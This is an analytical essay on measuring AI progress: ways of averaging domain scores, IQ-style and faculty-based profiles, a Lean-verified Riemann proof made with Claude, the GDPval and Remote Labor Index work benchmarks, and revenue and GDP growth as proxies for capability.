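Adding up the points assumes that a strength in one domain can make up for a gap in another. Decision theorists call this compensability. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, allows much less of it. Suppose a model scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth:

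- Arithmetic mean: (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%
- Geometric mean: (90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The rules also reward different improvements:

| Ten domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 1% | 81.1% | 57% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% |

Under the arithmetic mean, raising a model's weakest domain from 0% to 10% adds one point to its overall score, the same as raising a strong domain from 90% to 100%. Under the geometric mean, the first improvement raises the overall score from 0% to 72%, while the second has no effect while the weakest domain is still at 0%.

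Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise based on a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for gaps. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati calculates Mₚ for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

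| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Further gains of that size needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 30 points | 1.4 |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% | 17 points | 4.5 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, which makes little difference.) GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. If scores kept rising at the same rate, a model would reach 100% after about three and a half years by the first rule and almost eleven by the second. Both estimates use practically the same models and domain scores.

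The strict measure also has oddities, because a single ability can change the score so much. A model with a true zero in one ability scores zero across the half of the range where p is negative, so nine perfect scores and one zero give an overall score of only about 36%. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while its coherence score would more than double, from 24% to about 54%.

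The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 earned 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one part of it, adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within that domain, the score fell from 70% to 19%. Any broad ability contains some narrow skill that a model lacks, so a strict averaging rule and a fine enough division can bring almost any score close to zero.

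Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its ARC-AGI-2 scores of between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. The best ARC-AGI-2 score has since reached 95.8%, but that doesn't prove that the model has almost all human abilities.

Arithmetic and geometric means can both misrepresent an uneven set of abilities. In 1953, surgery left Henry Molaison unable to form new long-term memories of facts and events. His IQ stayed above average, but he could not live on his own. An arithmetic mean of his abilities would hide his disability, while his memory score would pull a geometric mean so low that it hid nearly everything he could still do. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of scores for this reason. They warn that a model with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would have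 a kind of amnesia.

### Models on an IQ test

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the most widely used test of adult intelligence. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave parts of it to six models from the GPT-4 period, leaving out the tasks that require drawing or moving blocks. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. The average person scores 100 on the scale's indexes, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

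| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Most of the models' verbal and memory scores were higher than those of 99% of people. In perceptual reasoning, which includes completing patterns and noticing what is missing from a picture, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than 99% of people. GPT-4o's three scores average 116, which would suggest a fairly bright person with no particular weakness, despite its low score in perceptual reasoning.

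Because a test made for people has too low a ceiling to track later models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote harder tasks of the same kinds. They gave them to six Gemini models, which they count as six generations, although these are the Flash and Pro versions of three numbered series. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the six:

| Task | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
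|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition of a word | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Reversing a string of numbers | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Progress was uneven. Up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, models scored much higher on algebra problems posed in words than on the same mathematics posed in pictures. The study interprets this gap as a sign of a built-in bias toward language, and its summary describes models' ability to organize visual information as largely stagnant. But its latest results weaken both claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both kinds of algebra and missed fewer than half as many anomalies in pictures as Gemini 1.5 Flash.

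These later scores can't show whether the models have caught up with people, because the new tasks have no human norms. A score of 80% might be far above the average person's or below it. The study therefore compares the old models with people and measures progress among the new ones, but it doesn't place both on a single scale.

### Scales with descriptions and with people

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), which rates questions by what they demand on 18 scales covering kinds of reasoning, knowledge and attention. Each level on a scale has a defined meaning. On the spatial scale, a level 0 task is copying text without regard to layout, a level 3 task is picturing where a ball thrown in a light wind will land, and a level 5 task is writing assembly instructions for a complex machine. On most of the knowledge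 scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school and level 5 to graduate study.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and people checked a sample of the ratings. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. A score of 3 therefore describes what a model can do, and adding new models to the comparison does not change it.

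An international school test of 13- and 14-year-olds provides human reference points for some of the scales. Where a comparison was possible, models passed a student near the top fifth of that group in 2023 and 2024. The best models have now passed level 5 on every group of scales, and most of the trends look like straight lines. However, no question is rated above level 5, so estimates for the strongest models rest on questions that are easy for them. The questions also use only text, which leaves out the images and sounds on which GPT-5 lost many points.

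Google DeepMind's framework, published in March 2026, builds the human comparison into the score itself. It names ten faculties:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- two that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition

Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system and their sample of adults the same private tasks, then reporting the percentage of people the system beats on each of ten faculties, without combining the percentages. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on each.

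Most people would fail the standard of scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would.

The framework's only profiles so far are of imaginary systems. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce, and many of the good tests that exist are public, which risks contaminating models' training data.

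The two frameworks also differ in how they treat tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a way to hide poor recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. If a developer adds a notebook that a model can consult the next day, the system's memory score might rise without any change in the model. An employer, who cares about the whole system, would count this as progress between generations, while someone studying how training improves models would want the score without the notebook.

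### What a mathematical record shows about breadth

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

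Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports similar results that year on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The ten-domain score tests mathematics only up to calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks for it in 2025, so progress in more advanced mathematics would not add a point. The cap makes sense for a measure of breadth, since otherwise a model could make up for having no memory by proving more theorems. But it also means that two generations can have the same score even if one is vastly better at mathematics.

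If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, we could safely infer that they had many other abilities, such as learning a new game or remembering last week's meeting. Human abilities tend to go together, and nobody becomes a mathematician without years of learning and remembering. A model would reach the proof in a different way, so the same inference would be much weaker. Claude certainly has a broader range of abilities than a chess computer, but the evidence for that comes from tests in fields other than mathematics.

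The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis suggests breadth within mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But the model's abilities were uneven even within mathematics. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

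The proof was also joint work. Alpöge guided the search for months, starting from a simpler setting. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A score for the model alone would have to separate its contribution from his. Most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October needed only one prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance.

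Such results count against the strictest version of the weakest-link view, in which one missing ability limits all the others. If that were true, a model without lasting memory could not do important research. Nobody has published a memory score for the Claude model behind the proof, but files of earlier work and a human partner can clearly make up for much of a model's lack of lasting memory. They may help less in a job where the relevant experience is hard to write down.

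### Whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine

The main objection to all these profiles is that psychologists validated their tests on people. A test measures the same ability in two groups only if equally able members of both groups have the same chance of getting each question right. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that measurement invariance needs separate evidence even for comparisons between families of models.

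In the digit span test, part of the Wechsler working-memory index, a person hears a string of digits once and has to hold it in mind. A language model receives the digits as text, which stays in its input while it answers, so the task is closer to copying from a page. Five of the six models scored at or near the maximum on the index, but this doesn't show that they have working memory.

A large vocabulary may be a poorer sign of reasoning in a model than in a person. People find rare words harder than common ones, but Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that the models they tested did about equally well on both. Nearly all the answers were correct, so there was little room for a difference to appear. If the pattern is real, a model's large vocabulary reflects how much text it was trained on.

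Abilities may not group together in models the way they do in people. On one set of four benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. A grouping of abilities that fits one generation of models may therefore fit the next one badly.

Tests designed for people have also failed to predict what models do. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that models' rankings on human psychological tests did not match their rankings on related practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions, even though the tests gave moderately consistent results. It is probably easier to give misleading answers to questions about attitudes than to ability tests, so this is only indirect evidence against the ten-domain score.

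One reply is to claim only that a score describes what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, and a model that cannot recall yesterday's conversation has failed at something useful, however it works internally. Burnell and colleagues also judge what a system accomplishes, not how. They would test each faculty with several kinds of task, so that a trick that works on one format does not determine the score. These replies are convincing as long as a score only describes performance on tasks like those tested, but they don't justify treating 57% as the amount of general intelligence that GPT-5 has.

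Researchers can test ADeLe's scales on the models themselves. If the scales capture something real, a model's profile should predict which new questions it will answer correctly. The predictions were about as good as those of other methods or better, and they held up better on unfamiliar kinds of question. The same analysis found that many benchmarks labeled as tests of reasoning also demand other abilities or miss parts of what they claim to cover. A profile may not predict how well a model does a job, because most jobs don't consist of short, written questions.

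## Testing models on paid work

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do a job is to give it work that someone paid a person to do. Such work has a price, a client who had to be satisfied, and a professional's finished product to compare the model's against. Exam questions have none of these, and the best models now answer many of them almost perfectly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped saturated knowledge tests from its evaluations and added tasks such as producing documents and spreadsheets.

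Two large tests of paid work appeared in the autumn of 2025, and their results seem to conflict. GPT-5's work was at least as good as a professional's on about 39% of tasks in GDPval, compared with 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to sample the work behind US gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose the tasks in four steps:

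1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. GPT-4o labeled the tasks of each occupation, as a government database lists them, as digital or not. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks did, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency.
3. In each sector they kept up to five digital occupations with the highest total wages. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and real estate brokers, earn about $3 trillion a year.
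4. Professionals in each occupation wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, 1,320 in all. OpenAI published 220 of them.

The professionals had 14 years of experience on average. Each task includes a request, the product the professional made, and often reference files. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote for a client. Tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and each task's price is the time it takes multiplied by the occupation's median wage.

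Another professional in the same occupation grades the model by reading the request and comparing two unlabeled products, one from the model and one from the person. Each comparison takes over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two graders of the same product agreed 71% of the time, with cases where only one of them chose a tie counted as half an agreement.

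| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (best at launch) | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The GPT-5.2 Pro score comes from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and the last three from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

The score counts ties in the model's favor, so a model matches the professionals when it wins as often as it loses, not when it scores 50%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% of comparisons, tied 21% and lost 29%, so models had passed the professionals on this test by February 2026. The test compared models with one experienced professional per task, on self-contained digital tasks. This is a much narrower standard for human level than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's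 Charter.

GDPval no longer separates the best models well. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, but the launch results are based on 220 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.4 points. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on the professional's work. And about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed, which gives newer models an unfair advantage. One of these tasks is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

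When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported scores on a different version of the test, GDPval-AA (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). In this version, Artificial Analysis compares models' work with other models' work instead of with a person's. The scores are Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, so on the usual Elo scale Sol would win about 81% of comparisons between them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version fixes the scale by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866. The test can therefore still rank new models, but it has no human score to compare them with.

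### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests models on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and bought examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects and published only 10 of them.

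Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product, and nearly all include the price. In one, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five short animations to advertise a set of earbuds. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Together the projects are worth $143,991.

Evaluators compare a model's work with a professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. They excuse small flaws if the professional's work has similar ones. A project passes if at least two of three evaluators approve it, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time and needed only 11 minutes on average, since most of the failures were obvious.

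The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 completed about four. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI products, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. The failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

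The automation rate has since risen several times over:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

These figures are scores on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last three date from July 2026, when Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5.

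Some of the increase came from a better setup. The original computer-use setup limited models to one hour per project by default. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models got up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the money ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5. But Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 completed only about 4% of the projects, even though it already had much more time and software than the first models. Much of the later rise therefore probably came from the newer models themselves, though the critic and the larger budgets may have helped.

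Human evaluators are still necessary. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge grade the same work, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones. Judging the work requires opening it in professional software, which AI agents are bad at using. For one apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that anyone who opened it could see didn't match.

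### Why the same model scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks and 6.3% of RLI projects. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

**Task length.** RLI projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But on the RLI, models' success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so length alone can't explain the gap between the two benchmarks' results. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and take only minutes to finish some that take people hours. With so few successes on the RLI, a moderate effect of length could easily go undetected.

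Both tests give the model all the context it needs, so context doesn't explain the gap either. Supplying it makes both tests easier than most jobs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the model must find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones. Its tasks take people only two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. Its makers deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so the irrelevant files are only part of the reason for the low score.

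**File formats** are probably the largest cause. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and models usually deliver documents, spreadsheets or slides. RLI projects mostly call for video, 3D models, architectural drawings or sound. Models are weaker at these, and the software available to them is often worse. In the RLI's Linux setup, models had to use free alternatives to programs such as Photoshop.

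GDPval graders judge which product is better, while RLI graders judge whether the model's work matches the professional's and is acceptable to a client. The two standards overlap, because a win or tie on GDPval also means matching the professional. If GDPval graders had judged only whether the work was usable, the gap between the two benchmarks' scores at launch would have been wider. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings and called it acceptable but weaker in about 48%. If the sample was typical, about 82% of GPT-5's products were usable, compared with the 39% that won or tied.

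**Share of the job covered.** A GDPval task is one piece of a job, while an RLI project is a complete commission in which every part has to be good enough. If success on each part were independent, the chances would multiply, as with complete answers on the business-school cases, and a model that did each part well enough 85% of the time would complete about 20% of ten-part projects. But longer projects presumably have more parts, and models don't fail them more often, so this explanation has the same weakness as the one based on task length.

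The choice of projects also lowers RLI scores. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. If such work made up a fifth of the index and GPT-5.5 completed 80% of it, the model's overall score would be 21% instead of 6.3%. The RLI is a good measure of progress on work that is still hard for AI, but it underestimates the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

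### How large the gains between generations are

The two tests also disagree about how much models improved between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026:

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 39.0% | 84.9% | 45.9 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| RLI | 1.7% | 6.3% | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The gain was ten times as large on GDPval as on the RLI when measured in points. It was larger on the RLI when measured as a ratio of scores, though that ratio compares about four completed projects with 15, and the setup had changed. Both tests show that models got better at paid work, but they don't measure how much better models became at paid work in general, because each score depends on how many tasks were just easy enough for the newer model to complete.

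The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain on newer tests of office work. OpenAI reported a rise from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, while Artificial Analysis found a rise from 60% to 69% on its own version of the test. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard of 122 professional tasks, the share of tasks fully passed rose 12 points, from 30.3% to 42.6%, while the average score rose 25 points, from 48.4% to 73.1%.

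### What the scores are worth in dollars

One can convert a success rate into the value of the work a model could complete by multiplying it by the average price:

value completed = success rate × price of the human work

Subtracting the costs of checking the work and running the model gives the saving:

saving = value completed − cost of checking − cost of running the model

The example below makes these assumptions:

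- The model is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive work.
- A win, tie or acceptance means that the client can use the work unchanged.
- The person checking always recognizes a failure, and a professional then redoes the whole task at full price.
- Checking a GDPval task costs $86, the average for the launch models, and running GPT-5.5 on it costs $1, slightly more than GPT-5 did.
- Checking an RLI project takes 20 minutes at $22 an hour, roughly the freelancers' average rate, and the model spends its full budget.

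| Per task or project | GPT-5.5 on GDPval | GPT-5.5 on the RLI | Fable 5 on the RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the human work | $361 | $633 | $633 |
| Success rate | 84.9% | 6.25% | 15.8% |
| Value completed | $306 | $40 | $100 |
| Cost of checking | $86 | $7 | $7 |
| Cost of running the model | $1 | $50 | $150 |
| Saving | $219 | −$17 | −$57 |

By this calculation, GPT-5.5 saves about 61% of the cost of GDPval tasks but loses money on RLI projects. Fable 5 completes more than twice as much RLI work as GPT-5.5 but loses more money because its budget is larger. These losses are upper estimates, since the models often spend less than the limit. A sensible client would also give a model only the kinds of project it does well, such as logos and sound effects.

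The first assumption probably overstates the value of the work models complete on the RLI. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, because the ones it completed were cheaper than average. If the same holds for newer models, the value completed falls to about $19 per project for GPT-5.5 and $48 for Fable 5. Ranking models by dollars earned instead of projects completed can also change their order. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180.

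GDPval's tasks cover only part of the work in its 44 occupations. Multiplying GPT-5.5's 84.9% by the $3 trillion a year that people in those occupations earn therefore gives a figure that is far too high, $2.5 trillion.

### From a task to a job

Suppose an office worker spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks like those in GDPval, and the rest on meetings, calls and deciding what to do next. A GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's attempt takes 109. If the worker checks every attempt and redoes the failures, the 15 hours shrink as follows:

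| Model | Success rate | Time the 15 hours of tasks now take | Saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 13.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3 hours | 8.7 hours |
| A perfect model | 100% | 4.0 hours | 11.0 hours |

GPT-5.5 saves this worker almost five times as much time as GPT-5, but even a model with a perfect score would save only about a quarter of the week. Better models could save more if people learned to check their work faster, or if the models did some of the work in the other 25 hours, which GDPval doesn't test. Brand and Burnham likewise expect models that score high on such tests to lead people to delegate and check more, but not to automate whole professions.

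Much of the work that the two tests leave out is finding out what needs to be done. In both tests the model receives a complete request, whereas in an office someone has to notice that a customer has stopped ordering, decide that this matters more than the monthly report, and work out who has the figures.

The tests also leave out dealing with people. The models work from a single request and deliver once, without asking the client questions or revising the work after a complaint. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and the RLI excludes tutoring, customer service and project management. The RLI comes closer to testing a whole job because freelancers often sell complete projects, but it doesn't test winning the client and agreeing on the price, which they also have to do.

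Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the model's work. Reviewers rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic. If nobody checked the work and each such mistake cost $20,000, the average cost would be $366 per task, slightly more than the $361 a professional would charge.

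## Using revenue, productivity and growth as a proxy for intelligence

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test models on tasks researchers selected. Revenue and productivity figures reflect the work people actually give to models, including messy work that no test covers. Some people therefore think these figures measure progress better than any test score.

### The case for measuring in money

A dollar is a real unit and revenue has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a company's revenue doubled or that it grew more this year than last. Buyers also test what they pay for. A customer who keeps getting bad work from a model stops paying, even if the developer trained the model to do well on a benchmark.

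Machines that could do most human work cheaply should also show up clearly in economic statistics. If they took over half of all working hours at almost no cost, and the people they replaced moved to equally productive work, output per hour of human work would double. Spread over ten years, that would add about 7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, several times the usual rate in rich countries. Over twenty years, it would add about 3.5 points a year.

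The best-known advocate of this kind of test is Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. In the February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that a company announcing it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce similar growth, which he put at 5% a year after inflation for developed countries. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

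Nadella had a reason to favor a demanding test, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology then excluded any AGI, but that doesn't make it a bad test. The test measures growth across the whole economy rather than AI companies' sales, because he expects the industries that use AI to be the big winners. OpenAI's Charter and OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft also defined AGI in economic terms.

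Some critics of capability scores argue more modestly that money is the least bad measure available, while accepting that it doesn't measure intelligence. Nobody can say how much more intelligent a model becomes when it gains 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whereas a customer who pays twice as much for a new model shows that it is worth at least that much to them. Many of the reasons people care about AI progress, such as jobs and incomes, are also economic.

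### From capability to measured output

A model's new ability appears in economic statistics only after several steps. Someone builds a product around the model, and customers adopt it and reorganize their work to use it. Competition sets the price, and statisticians record the result. Each step can change the size of the gain or delay it.

Products often arrive later than the abilities they use. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. On average, they had used AI for programming for 19 months, but AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, for only seven. A company can also increase its sales with a better product built on the same model.

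Adoption takes time even when the product works. Nadella calls it a problem of changing processes and gives the example of how a multinational company made forecasts before personal computers. Faxes went around, someone turned them into a memo, and people entered their numbers. Spreadsheets and email could replace this only after the company changed how its staff prepared forecasts. Models could already complete many programming tasks that take people hours when, in February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's agent Claude Code produced about 4% of the code changes saved on GitHub.

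Tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain from those it does. If AI makes a share s of someone's work k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI makes half the work in a job ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast. A much better model that makes that half a hundred times as fast raises the overall speed-up only to 2.0, so output hardly changes. Output can rise much more when AI spreads to the remaining tasks. If AI still makes the work it covers ten times as fast, raising its share of the work from 50% to 90% lifts the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 5.3, and covering the last 10% lifts it to 10. Steady progress in capability could therefore produce years of small economic gains followed by very large ones.

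Checking code is one of these bottlenecks in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

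Competition can push a model's price far below its value to customers. Suppose a model saves a customer $100 on a task and costs $1 to run. A company with no competitors could charge almost $100. If a second company offers an equally good model, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $1. Revenue from the task then falls by nearly 99%, even though the model is just as capable and still saves the customer $100.

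METR's survey gives a rough idea of how large this benefit might be. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. For someone who earns $8,000 a month, that is $2,320, far more than a $200 subscription. METR considers this evidence weak. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the salaries, and some participants offered to give up more than their estimated salary.

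Lower prices can also increase use, as Nadella says happened when companies moved from buying servers to renting computing in the cloud. Revenue rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, so after a 90% price cut, use has to grow more than tenfold.

Subsidies distort revenue in the other direction. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if its revenue that quarter was $12.5 billion, a quarter of its reported yearly rate, it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Much of the spending goes to research and training future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its answers below the cost of producing them. But some customers might leave if prices had to cover all of the company's costs.

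Official statistics mostly count what people buy and sell. If someone writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, measured output can fall even though that person is better off.

### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

In September 2026, Axios and other news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. A few weeks later the figure was $50 billion, although the business had not shrunk. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the difference came from how companies count sales through partners.

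Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $30. Anthropic records $100 as revenue and the provider's $30 as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, $70. Both methods comply with standard accounting rules. OpenAI's investors wanted a figure they could compare directly with Anthropic's, and the $70 billion was an attempt to provide one.

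This choice of method raises OpenAI's reported revenue by 40%, almost as much as the 50% growth that Landymore reports between the second and third quarters. Anyone comparing the September and October figures would have concluded that OpenAI had lost 29% of its revenue in about a month.

Annualizing revenue adds more uncertainty. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, explains that an annualized figure typically extends the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year. For instance, $4.2 billion in one month becomes about $50 billion. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation, but according to Landymore, the company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of customers' usage over a year, so the result is partly a forecast.

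At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue figure was still about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a target of around $62 billion. Revenue would therefore indicate no progress over those two months, even though OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in that time, which is one of the two models that lead the ECI, as Hong notes.

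A better explanation is that revenue depends on how a company's models compare with its competitors' models. The Wall Street Journal attributed the slowdown partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini cites an early tester who was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer but recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Google's Neon model, which came out in late November, was also gaining users. If two companies share a market equally and both improve their models, the one that improves less can still lose customers.

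Adding up the revenue of all AI companies would remove the effect of customers switching between them, but falling prices would still affect the total. The companies would first have to count partner sales the same way.

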